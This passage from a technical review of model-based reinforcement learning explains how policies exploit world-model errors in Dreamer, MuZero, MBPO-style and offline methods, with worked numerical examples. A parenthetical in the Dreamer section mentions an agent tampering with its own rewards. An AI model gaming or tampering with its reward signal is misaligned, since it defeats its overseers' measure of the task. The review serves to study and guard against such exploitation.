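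One response is to check each action before the robot takes it. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter, trained inside the ensemble, that replaces a dangerous action with the nearest one expected to keep the robot safe. The filter counts entering an uncertain region as a failure, like a crash. As data accumulate, the uncertain regions shrink and the filter allows more actions. The filter cut failures by a factor of about a hundred compared with methods that only keep the expected number of failures within a set limit. However, it offers no strict guarantee, and it depends on the ensemble being uncertain where it is wrong.

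### Where to cut a rollout

MBPO uses the same rollout length everywhere, although a model is usually more accurate in some states than in others. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) instead end each rollout when the ensemble members' disagreement passes a threshold. They first tested the idea on a simulated pendulum with known physics. The training data formed a spiral through the possible angles and speeds. The members of an ensemble trained on this data disagreed little along the spiral, which was also where their predictions were accurate.

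The MACURA method measures disagreement by comparing the bell curves of every pair of networks and averaging the differences. A rollout continues until its disagreement passes a threshold or it reaches ten steps. In each round, the program records the disagreement after the first imagined step of every rollout, takes the level that 95% of the rollouts stay below, and multiplies it by a factor chosen for the task. The threshold is the average of these values over all rounds so far.

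MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO on most MuJoCo tasks and often reached a higher final score than SAC. Part of the gain came from the random variation MACURA added to its real actions, which MBPO did not use in the main comparison. Without that variation, MACURA did much worse on the humanoid task.

If the factor is too high, the policy exploits the model. Training also becomes unstable if the factor is too low, probably because the remaining imagined data are too narrow and the value estimates overfit to them. Training diverged when Frauenknecht and colleagues replaced the pairwise comparison with a score from an earlier method.

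Small errors can still add up in a rollout that never crosses the threshold. In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) address this with Infoprop, the method used on the Mini Wheelbot. They noticed that switching between networks makes the imagined world more random than the real one, because it adds the networks' disagreement to the environment's noise. Infoprop treats each sampled prediction as a noisy measurement of what would really happen and moves it towards the ensemble's consensus.

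Suppose the environment's own randomness has variance 1. If disagreement among the models adds a variance of 0.25, Infoprop keeps 1/(1 + 0.25) = 80% of the sample's distance from the consensus, and the remaining uncertainty about the true state has variance 0.2. If disagreement adds a variance of 4, Infoprop keeps 20%, and the remaining variance is 0.8. The rollout ends when this uncertainty exceeds one limit at a single step or when its sum over the rollout exceeds another.

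With this correction, Frauenknecht and colleagues got state-of-the-art results for methods of this type, using much longer rollouts. But the randomness they removed had helped protect ME-TRPO's policies, so Infoprop depends more on stopping rollouts before too much error builds up. The calculation also assumes that the networks' errors average roughly zero wherever the method uses the model.

### When all the members are wrong

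Disagreement measures only the errors that differ between networks. Suppose each network's prediction of an angle has its own error, with a standard deviation of 1 degree, plus an error shared by all the networks, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The networks' predictions will differ by about 1 degree, however large the shared error is. Averaging five networks reduces the individual error to about 0.45 degrees but leaves the shared error unchanged, so the typical error is still about 5.02 degrees, and with 20 networks it is 5.005 degrees.

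The networks are likely to share errors, because resampling cannot fill a gap in the recordings and networks of the same design tend to extrapolate in similar ways.

Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) reported a case of this kind in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*. They trained a latent world model on 96,000 frames of expert driving in CARLA, a driving simulator, and attached five separate predictors, using the disagreement among them as the uncertainty signal. They also trained a small classifier, or probe, to tell from a latent state whether an obstacle was ahead.

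They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with an obstacle scores higher than one without. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The probe's AUC was 0.85 on latent states updated with camera images. On imagined states it fell to 0.79 after one step and 0.71 after 15, as information about the obstacle faded from the rollout. The disagreement score's AUC was barely better than chance, at 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15, and Kwon and colleagues conclude that the predictors "share the same blind spot".

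In driving tests, the planner avoided all 28 obstacles when it received their coordinates from the simulator. On one route, it avoided all nine obstacles with this help and none without it. These results don't isolate the world model's fault, because Kwon and colleagues removed six avoidance mechanisms at once, including one that overrode the steering. The probe results are also limited because they come from one trained model. The probe was trained only on states updated with images, so its readings of imagined states may be partly wrong. The planner also gave a small reward for disagreement, so the experiments didn't test a cautious planner, though a penalty would have relied on the same uninformative signal.

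The problem may be worse for latent models than for models of physical quantities such as joint angles. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of latent model used in Dreamer on four control tasks, with imagined rollouts of 50 steps. When rollouts started from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level for familiar states, while the predicted body positions moved further and further from the true ones. The model also overestimated rewards.

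Berger and colleagues suggest that these rollouts drift towards situations common in the training data, whether or not the real robot would reach them. The predictors are well trained on those situations, so their predictions agree. The situations a trained agent often encounters also tend to be successful ones, which would explain the inflated rewards. For comparison, Berger and colleagues also examined an ensemble that predicted physical quantities. Its rollouts from unfamiliar states became unstable and its disagreement stayed high, so a threshold on disagreement could have detected them. They inferred the drift from plots of the rollouts and treat it as an observation that needs further study.

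Filtering by disagreement can still improve performance in latent models. Liu and colleagues used the disagreement score both as an exploration bonus and to discard imagined rollouts with too many unusually uncertain states. In CARLA, their agent drove 502 metres on average, compared with 391 for DreamerV3. Its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449, but about the same per metre driven. The filter compares each state's disagreement with the average at that step, so it would miss a rise that affected all rollouts equally.

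Tran and Yu don't use an ensemble. During training, their agent compares the best plan it can find with what its policy would do, running both several times in the same world model. It follows the plan only if the predicted advantage is more than twice the standard deviation of the policy's results. Average success on three difficult manipulation tasks was 53%, compared with 32% when the agent always followed the plan. Tran and Yu acknowledge that the test doesn't correct errors shared by both predictions, and a plan that goes through a wall gap that exists only in the model could still pass easily.

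An agent that explores by seeking disagreement among its models gets no bonus for visiting places where they all make the same mistake, so it has no particular reason to go there. A planner that exploits the mistake will visit those places because the false prediction makes the plan look good, and the failed attempt then becomes training data. The CARLA model learned from a fixed set of expert drives, so its planner's collisions were never added to the training data.

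## Dreamer: policies trained in imagined latent rollouts

Dreamer is a family of agents that train their policies almost entirely on imagined rollouts of latent states. *Biased Dreams* found that, in this type of model, ensemble disagreement stayed low while prediction errors grew. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), the original Dreamer represented each state with continuous values drawn from normal distributions, DreamerV2 replaced these with discrete variables and learned to play Atari games, and DreamerV3 rescaled its reward and value predictions so that the same settings work for very different tasks.

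*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, and *Nature* published a version in 2025. Using the same settings throughout, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised algorithms across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings or a staged curriculum. Every agent trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, using one graphics processor for nine days.

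### Two estimates of the same state

DreamerV3's world model is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). Its latent state has two parts. The memory h_t summarises the past, and a recurrent network computes it from the previous latent state and action. The variable z_t describes the present moment, and the model has two ways of estimating it:

- The encoder uses the memory and the current observation x_t: z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t). This estimate is called the posterior.
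- The dynamics predictor uses only the memory: ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t). This estimate is called the prior.

Suppose the agent opens a door. Before the next image arrives, the dynamics predictor might assign a 70% chance to an empty room and a 30% chance to a monster. The encoder then receives the image and assigns a 100% chance to the monster. Training reduces the KL divergence between the two estimates, which here is ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss ignores any divergence below 1 nat, so that the model doesn't learn latent states that are easy to predict only because they leave out information.

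Three other networks take h_t and z_t as input: the reward head, a continuation head that predicts whether the episode goes on, and a decoder that reconstructs the observation. All three learn from recorded experience, where the encoder receives every image. Imagined rollouts have no images, so the heads receive states from the dynamics predictor alone.

### Sixteen steps and a critic

To train the policy, DreamerV3 encodes situations from its recordings and imagines a rollout of 16 states from each. The policy network, called the actor, chooses the actions. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of each state, and the program calculates a return backwards from the end of the rollout:

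R_t = r_t + γc_t[(1 − λ)v_{t+1} + λR_{t+1}], with R_T = v_T at the last state.

Here r_t is the predicted reward, c_t is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, and v is the critic's estimate. The parameter λ sets how much the return relies on later predicted rewards instead of the critic. The actor learns to repeat actions whose returns exceed the critic's estimate.

The discount factor γ is 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, far longer than the rollout. The critic has to estimate the return beyond the rollout, and this lets small errors grow. If λ is 0.95 and the reward head overestimates reward by 0.01 in every imagined state, the return from the first state initially rises by only about 0.1. But the critic learns from that return, and its inflated estimates enter the next round of returns. If nothing corrects it, the error settles at 0.01/(1 − 0.997) ≈ 3.3.

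### Four ways to inflate an imagined return

The dynamics predictor can leave out hazards. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) ran the same actions in the real environment and in imagination. In Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, lava appeared in the real game from the second step but never in the imagined one. Errors can also make outcomes look worse than they are, as when a simulated walking robot fell over in imagination but kept walking in the real environment. The actor's training favours errors like the missing lava, which make outcomes look better.

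The reward head can be wrong even when the predicted state is roughly right, because it learned on states informed by images. *Perception into Imagination* (2026) addresses this mismatch in a navigation agent. The program starts from a recorded state and follows the recorded actions for several steps without images. It then trains the reward head to predict the recorded rewards from the resulting states, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This teaches the head to cope with imperfect predictions along recorded routes, though not along new routes that the actor invents. (If the agent has tampered with its rewards, the head also learns the tampered values.)

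DreamerV3's reward head can also make large errors. It assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values, spaced exponentially from about -485 million to 485 million, and predicts their weighted average. Putting one millionth of the probability on the highest value would add about 485 to the prediction. Hafner and colleagues noticed that randomly initialised reward heads and critics could predict large rewards early in training, which delayed learning. They start both with output weights of zero, which makes every value equally likely, so the positive and negative values cancel out.

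The continuation head can miss the end of an episode. If the agent steps into lava and the head predicts a 90% chance of continuing, 90% of the value predicted beyond that point still counts. *Maximum Entropy Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) added such a head to Dreamer because an agent without one may pursue unreachable rewards in states past the end of the episode.

In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3 on a series of small grid mazes and helped it remember earlier ones by having the actor imitate the best-scoring quarter of its imagined rollouts. In a maze with lava, episodes lasted about 10 steps and imagined rollouts lasted 15, so 99.7% of the rollouts reached an ending. The continuation head recognised real endings almost perfectly, but the rule for scoring rollouts kept adding value after the episode had ended. Correcting the rule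 raised the share of later tests the agent passed in this maze from 27%, 19% and 42% in three runs to 95%, 100% and 67%.

Nijjer's new rule also stopped rollouts that ended with a high value estimate from the critic from outranking rollouts that reached the goal in imagination. A critic can overestimate value because it learns partly from its own estimates. DreamerV3 limits this by keeping the critic close to a slowly changing average of its earlier versions, and by training it on both imagined rewards (weight 1) and recorded ones (weight 0.3).

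Relying less on the critic means relying more on the dynamics predictor and reward head. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes choosing, separately for each rollout, where to switch from predicted rewards to the critic's value estimate, based on an estimate of how typical each imagined state is of the data. This helps only if the critic is more reliable than the model at the chosen point.

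### No penalty for uncertainty

DreamerV3's actor maximises the imagined return plus a small bonus for varied actions. Neither term depends on how uncertain the model is, so the objective does not favour a plan through well-known states over one with the same predicted return through states the agent has never visited. The protection against exploitation comes from other parts of the design.

As in MBPO, Dreamer's rollouts are short and start from recorded situations, and the agent keeps acting in the real environment while its model, actor and critic train. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* measured the effect of fresh data, though with a different kind of agent and much longer rollouts. On games played by the current policy, the original model predicted 1.79 times as many tower falls as occurred. After retraining on the policy's games, its count was within 16% of the actual number.

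In one test, Nijjer froze the world model and, without fresh data, tried to restore a skill the actor had lost. Standard imagination training failed in all three runs. In one, the real return rose to 0.84 and then fell to 0.38, and in another it fell to zero. Imitating the best imagined rollouts from the same frozen model restored the skill in all three runs. Nijjer attributes the failures to instability in the actor's usual learning method. The same pattern could also occur if the actor exploited errors in the frozen model, and comparing imagined with real returns during those runs would help distinguish the two explanations.

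Randomness may also provide some protection, as it did in Doom. DreamerV3 mixes 1% uniform randomness into every discrete latent variable to keep training stable. With 32 such variables, at least one is drawn from the uniform part in about 28% of imagined steps, and this happens at least once in 99% of rollouts with 15 transitions. This would often disrupt an exploit that depends on an exact latent state. However, Berger and colleagues found that models with discrete latent states overestimated rewards much as models with continuous ones did.

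### Imagined reward against real reward

The largest reported gap comes from Khassanov (2026), in *When the World Model Lies*. Khassanov trained DreamerV3 five times on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. The return in real tests stayed below 0.05. The table gives averages over the five runs and the ratio calculated from those averages.

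| Real steps | Imagined reward | Recorded reward | Ratio | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 50 | 0.65 |
| 200,000 | 0.40 | 0.008 | 50 | 0.35 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 | 67 | 0.22 |
| 400,000 | 1.20 | 0.018 | 67 | 0.18 |
| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 | 50 | 0.15 |

The ratio of imagined to recorded reward, which Khassanov emphasises, was 50 at both 100,000 and 500,000 steps, while the absolute gap grew from about 0.1 to 1.47. AntMaze normally gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so if these figures are averages per step, the final imagined reward is higher than the real maximum for any step. The recorded rewards come from the agent's stored experience, which includes the behaviour of earlier policies, so the ratio doesn't compare the same actions in imagination and reality. The near-zero test returns are better evidence that the policy failed.

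Khassanov proposes using the KL divergence between the model's two state estimates as an early warning, and reports that it collapses about 50,000 steps before the gap opens, with a correlation of −0.91. The averages in the table do not clearly support this. Khassanov suggests intervening when the divergence falls below 0.5, and using another remedy when the gap exceeds 0.1. If the values change evenly between rows, the gap exceeds 0.1 just after 100,000 steps, but the divergence does not fall below 0.5 until about 150,000, so the warning comes after the gap has opened. The correlation is also weak evidence, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated.

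An accurate model would also produce a low divergence. Khassanov proposes giving the dynamics loss more weight when the divergence is low, but divergences below 1 nat don't affect the standard DreamerV3 loss, so the extra weight would have little effect there. Another proposal is to train five reward heads and subtract their disagreement from the reward. Khassanov's claim that all the remedies together would make the gap 14 times smaller is a prediction from a model, not an experimental result.

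When the robot received rewards throughout the maze, the gap stayed below 0.05, and Khassanov concludes that sparse reward is the root cause. This is plausible for AntMaze, where a reward head has very few successes to learn from. But sparse reward can't be the only cause of inflated rewards, because Berger and colleagues found them on tasks with frequent rewards. Their comparison is cleaner than Khassanov's because they executed each imagined action sequence in the simulator. Reward predictions were accurate when images kept updating the latent state and too high when the model ran without images, which suggests that the imagined states are the main source of error. However, their rollouts were about three times as long as those DreamerV3 trains on.

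Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, found only small gaps between predicted and actual returns after adding a decision-time planner to the original Dreamer. At each step, the planner makes five slight variations of the policy's intended action sequence, improves each with one gradient step, and executes the first action of the best one. They tested three trained agents for ten episodes each on Acrobot Swingup, in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. The task is classified as hard in benchmarks, but its rewards are frequent.

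Spieler and Behnke suggest that the short horizon and constant replanning kept the gap small. The search also had few chances to find errors, because it used only 75 model evaluations per action. PlaNet, an earlier agent that searches a similar model with CEM, used 120,000. The agent scored only 147 out of 1,000 on average, so its model was mostly predicting poor results accurately. The AntMaze agents, by contrast, did badly while their models predicted success.

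### Dreamer 4: Minecraft from recordings

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never practised in the game. If its policy had found a shortcut that worked only in the model, there would have been no fresh game data to expose it during training.

Dreamer 4 replaces the RSSM with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and has 2 billion parameters. Training has three phases. In the first, the world model learns to predict the recordings. The second adds a reward head and a policy that imitates the human players. The third freezes the transformer and improves the policy on imagined rollouts that start from recorded situations.

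The main restraint in the last phase is a penalty for departing from a frozen copy of the imitation policy. The training objective subtracts 0.3 times the KL divergence of the new policy from this copy. If the new policy always takes an action that the copy would take half the time, the penalty is 0.3 × ln 2 ≈ 0.2. For an action that the copy would take once in a thousand times, it is 0.3 × ln 1,000 ≈ 2.1. The policy therefore tends to stay with behaviour from the human recordings, where the model has data. The penalty depends only on how unusual an action is for the copy, so it does little to discourage a familiar action whose outcome the model predicts wrongly.

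The policy update also depends only on whether each return was above or below the critic's estimate. Hafner and colleagues chose this method to balance tasks with different reward scales. It also prevents a rollout with an enormous false reward from counting more than one whose return is slightly better than expected.

Two other measures keep the world model itself from becoming too optimistic. Hafner and colleagues chose half of the training clips because the player completed one of the tasks, and they left these clips out when training the dynamics "to avoid optimistic generations". Suppose a risky jump succeeds 30% of the time in all recordings but 90% in the selected clips. A model trained on equal numbers of jumps from each group would predict a 60% success rate. The part of the transformer that predicts the future also receives no information about the current task. Otherwise, it might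 learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find diamonds.

Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. An imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Training in imagination also improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation policy, especially at the harder stages, so at least part of what the policy learned in the model worked in the real game. The comparison doesn't show how much each safeguard contributed.

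The model's accuracy probably helped too. A human player completed 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4's model, compared with 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. In Oasis, large structures that nobody had built appeared soon after the player placed a few blocks. A policy rewarded for building could exploit that by placing a few blocks and waiting. Dreamer 4's model still has only 9.6 seconds of memory, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change over time. Those changes could inflate imagined returns for a policy rewarded for obtaining the items.

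## MuZero: tree search in a model that predicts only reward, value and policy

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has a world model that predicts only rewards, the value of a situation, and the actions that the agent's own search would favour. Unlike Dreamer, it does not learn to reconstruct its observations, which ties Dreamer's latent states to real situations. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented MuZero as a successor to AlphaZero, which had mastered Go, chess and shogi with the rules built into its search. MuZero matched AlphaZero in all three games without being given the rules and set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games.

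### Three functions trained together

The model consists of three neural networks:

- The representation function h encodes the observations so far as a latent state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t).
- The dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action and predicts the reward and the next latent state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f estimates a policy and a value from a latent state: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

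To train the three networks, the program takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its first situation and applies g five times, using the actions the agent took. At every step it compares the predicted reward with the recorded one, and the predicted policy with how often the agent's search tried each action at that point. It compares the predicted value with the final result in board games, and in Atari with the next few recorded rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows. It then adjusts all three networks together to reduce the sum of these errors.

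MuZero's training loss doesn't compare a predicted latent state with the one the representation function h would produce from the real observation at that moment, and it doesn't require a latent state to contain enough information to reconstruct the board. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) plotted both kinds of latent state for the same stretch of driving in Mountain Car, a simple driving task, and found that the two paths diverged.

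### How the prior steers the search

MuZero chooses each move by Monte Carlo tree search. Every simulation starts from the current latent state and moves down the tree, taking the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here Q is the average return found so far after taking the action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P, called the prior, is the probability that the predicted policy gives the action. N(s, a) counts the simulations that have taken the action, and N(s) is the total for all actions in that state. The factor c = 1.25 + ln[(N(s) + 19,653)/19,652] grows very slowly with N(s). When a simulation reaches an untried action, the model predicts one new latent state and its value, and the program averages this value into Q for every action along the path. After 50 simulations in Atari, or 800 in board games, the agent picks a move according to the visit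 counts.

Suppose there are two actions. The familiar one has a Q of 0.5. The other is really worth 0.2, but the model predicts 0.8 whenever the search tries it. Untried actions start with a Q of 0, and the first simulation takes the familiar action.

| Prior of the overrated action | Simulations before the search first tries it | Simulations until it has the most visits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
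| 10% | 31 | 63 |
| 1% | about 1,600 | about 3,200 |

With 50 simulations, the search never tries the overrated action if its prior is 1%, but visits it 19 times if its prior is 10%. A low prior suppresses good but unfamiliar actions just as strongly, which is one reason MuZero adds random noise to the prior during training on board games.

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that the shares of visits the search gives each action approximately maximise the average Q minus a penalty for departing from the prior. The penalty is a KL divergence, much like the one that keeps Dreamer 4 near human play, but its weight shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations. Going from 50 simulations to 800 cuts the weight to about a quarter, so a large enough search will follow the model's errors despite the prior.

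### What the model has to get right

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a model of this kind is good enough. Planning with values relies on the Bellman update, which estimates a state's value from the reward and the value of the next state:

T_π v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)],

where the policy π chooses the action and v is a function that assigns values to states. Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of value functions if they give the same update for every combination of the two, in every state.

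Suppose a door leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, and the value function rates these rooms 4 and 6. A model that always predicts a green room, rated 5, gives the right update, although the robot will never see a green room. But if a new task lowers the green room's rating to 0 and leaves the other two unchanged, the model's estimate of the next state's value is 5 too low.

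Each new policy or value function rules out more models. With 10 states and 2 actions, a transition model has 180 free parameters. If it must give correct updates for 2 independent policies and 5 independent value functions, at most 100 remain free, and with 10 independent value functions only the true model is left.

A small model trained to predict less can use its capacity for what planning needs. Grimm and colleagues compared training for value equivalence with training to predict the next state on three small tasks, using models with too little capacity to represent everything. Training for value equivalence led to better policies, especially when capacity was most limited.

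The drawback comes from the choice of policies. Grimm and colleagues describe MuZero's set as action sequences drawn from its own policy, so training requires the model to be accurate only for behaviour like the agent's own. But the search has to compare that behaviour with alternatives. If the model misjudges them, it will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, as the inevitability theorem implies. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) therefore argues that a model's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared set of policies, value functions and outcomes.

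### MuZero on unfamiliar actions

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how close trained models come to value equivalence. They had some reason to expect good results, because *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) had shown that a simplified version of MuZero's training loss puts an upper limit on the model's distance from value equivalence. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the total reward each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total in the real environment.

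For the agents' own behaviour, the error was close to zero over short sequences but grew steadily up to the 5 or 10 steps used in training. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their data. He et al. also tested every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 in the other two environments, and found larger errors for sequences the agent was less likely to take. Models from early in training were also inaccurate for the better policies that the same agent learned later, though this was less clear in Breakout. A search gains little from looking further ahead if the model gives a better policy the wrong value.

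These measurements ignore the direction of the error, so they do not show that the model overrates unfamiliar actions. In a more direct test of the harm, He et al. gave every action the same prior and replaced the value estimates at the ends of the tree with random rollouts in the model, so that the result depended on the model's predictions. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and worked only partly in Cart Pole. When they restored the learned prior, planning did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

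A good prior makes search more efficient even with a perfect model. But free search caught up quickly as the number of simulations rose when it used the true model, and not when it used the learned one. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues also confirmed that the learned prior kept the search on sequences that the model predicted more accurately.

The value estimates can be wrong about unfamiliar actions too. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) gave trained MuZero agents a breadth-first search, which tries all actions regardless of the prior and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even when a perfect simulator replaced the learned dynamics.

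Like Dreamer 4's penalty, MuZero's policy prior limits exploitation of model errors without measuring uncertainty. It is low both for actions the agent knows to be bad and for those it has hardly tried. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) carries the model's epistemic uncertainty up the search tree, but uses it to explore unfamiliar states, not to avoid them.

The prior gives less protection when the agent cannot collect new data. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested MuZero Unplugged, a version that learns from fixed recordings, on three small tasks. It did poorly when given only 1% of the data. Deep searches did badly even with many simulations, and limiting their depth helped a lot. The paper's alternative looks one step ahead and keeps the policy close to the better actions in the recordings.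 On 12 Atari games, it scored 194% and a scaled-down MuZero Unplugged scored 151%, where 100% matches the agent that made the recordings.

### Imagined moves after the game is over

AlphaZero's search used the rules to exclude illegal moves and to stop when a game ended. MuZero excludes illegal moves only at the root of the tree. Deeper in the tree, the search may place a stone on an occupied point or play on after a win. The model's predictions for such states look easy to exploit, since the states never occur in real games. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the networks as if a finished game stayed in its final state forever, so that they would keep predicting the same result after the game ended.

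The precaution seems to work. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained agents on five games and added a decoder that turns latent states back into boards or screen images. In one search tree for Gomoku, a game won by placing five stones in a row, White completed a row after Black had already won, and the predicted value still favoured Black. Across 500 games, the values remained accurate for about 10 moves past the end of the game.

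In ordinary play, predictions got worse with depth. Decoded boards in Go and Gomoku stayed clear for several moves but had blurred by move 20. Atari images deteriorated more, especially beyond the five steps used in training. Guei and colleagues argue that averaging protects the search, because Q is a mean of many predicted values. In 9×9 Go, overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled. In Pong they did not, but the error stayed within a narrow range. However, they measured these errors along recorded games. A search returns most often to moves the model rates highly, so the errors it encounters are less likely to cancel.

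Very large searches rely more heavily on the model. Guei and colleagues found that playing strength in Go and Gomoku kept rising with the number of simulations, while Pong scores did not change and scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Across the 57 Atari games, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that scores rose until about 100 simulations, then levelled off and declined slightly. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the budget from between 10 and 50 simulations to 625, the median score fell by 4.7 percentage points. These declines are consistent with model exploitation, but errors that simply build up with search depth could also cause them.

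### Measuring the errors that affect decisions

If only some errors matter for planning, a measure of those errors should predict success better than average error does. *Not All Errors Matter* tested this in a gridworld where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six affect the decision, such as the key's position and whether the agent is carrying it, and the other six describe distractions. Decision-relevant prediction error (DRPE) is the average, over the steps of a rollout, of

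Σ w_j(ŝ_j − s_j)²,

where ŝ_j is the predicted value of number j and s_j the true one. The weight w_j reflects how much the best achievable return changes when only that number changes, so it is zero for distractions.

Two of the models had nearly the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152, but the planner succeeded in 97% of episodes with the one whose errors were all in the distractions and in 37% with the one whose errors were mostly in relevant numbers. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for DRPE, where −1 would mean a lower error always went with more success.

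This result is partly built into the experiment. Forty-eight of the models were the true dynamics with added noise, and the planner read only the relevant numbers. Among the seven models that learned from data, neither measure ranked them reliably. The one with the lowest DRPE succeeded in just 4% of episodes. Its training had ignored errors in the distractions, and its rollouts drifted away from anything in the training data. (MuZero may avoid this particular failure, because its latent state can leave distractions out altogether.)

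A low average error can also hide a model's failure to predict a rare event that the task depends on. One model trained on random play had seen few key pickups and never learned that the agent carries the key afterwards. Its average errors were small, but the planner could not find a route through the door in the model and failed every time. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes a model, written as program code, that was accurate to within a billionth everywhere its developers had tested it, yet planning with it achieved almost none of the attainable return.

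### Less waste, but harder to inspect

MuZero's model does not have to reproduce details such as the brick patterns that the Doom agent's encoder reproduced, so it can use its capacity for what affects the score. But which details matter depends on the task. In the gridworld, noise in a colour signal did no harm until a new task used the colour to mark which of two goals was safe. Success then fell from 97% to 82%. A model trained only on the original task could have left the colour out entirely.

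Mistakes are also harder to find in MuZero. Ha and Schmidhuber could watch the fireballs vanish in their imagined game, but in MuZero an overrated plan shows up only as a high number. Decoding the latent states into images is of limited help, because a bad image is weak evidence of a bad prediction. In Breakout, Guei and colleagues' decoder could not show the ball even in latent states encoded directly from the screen, yet the agent averaged 359 points, so it must have had some information about where the ball was. In Gomoku, boards decoded from beyond the end of a game were blurry, but the values were right.

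Still, adding a decoder has little effect on playing strength. Guei et al. found no clear effect, and Hamrick et al. found that training MuZero to reconstruct observations made the model slightly more accurate without changing the overall results. The capacity saved by ignoring images seems to matter less in these games than it did in the deliberately small models of Grimm et al. The method of He et al. is a more dependable check because it compares predicted with real rewards, including for actions the agent would rarely take. But it requires an environment in which someone can safely try those actions.

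## MOPO and MOReL: penalising uncertainty when no new data can be collected

He and colleagues could check MuZero's predictions by trying unusual actions in the real game. In offline reinforcement learning nobody can do this, because the agent must learn a policy entirely from a fixed set of recordings, such as past patients' treatments or hours of human driving, before it acts.

An agent that keeps collecting data corrects its model's mistakes by acting on them, for example by driving into a wall that the model omits. With fixed recordings, the model stays wrong about the wall however long training lasts, and each policy update is another chance to find the error. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies from fixed recordings without any safeguard in *MOReL*. On three of four simulated robots, real performance rose at first and could then fall quickly after a few hundred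 updates. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, the finished policy had a predicted return of 3,656 and a real one of 2,810.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, kept MBPO's short rollouts from recorded states but changed the reward that the policy receives in imagination:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here r is the predicted reward, u estimates how wrong the model may be about this state and action, and λ sets how heavily that uncertainty is penalised. The policy can still visit states and actions unlike those in the data, but only where the extra predicted reward exceeds the penalty.

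Suppose a planner compares two ten-step plans. Plan A has a predicted reward of 1 per step, or 10 in total, but its uncertainty adds up to 5 because it passes through states the recordings barely cover. Plan B has a predicted reward of 0.7 per step, or 7 in total, and its uncertainty adds up to 1.

| λ | Plan A (10 − 5λ) | Plan B (7 − λ) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | A |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | A |
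| 0.75 | 6.25 | 6.25 | tie |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | B |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | B |

The planner switches from plan A to plan B at λ = 0.75. Whether this helps depends on plan A's true return, which is unknown. If plan B's true return is 7, switching gains 4 when plan A's is 3 and loses 3 when plan A's is 10.

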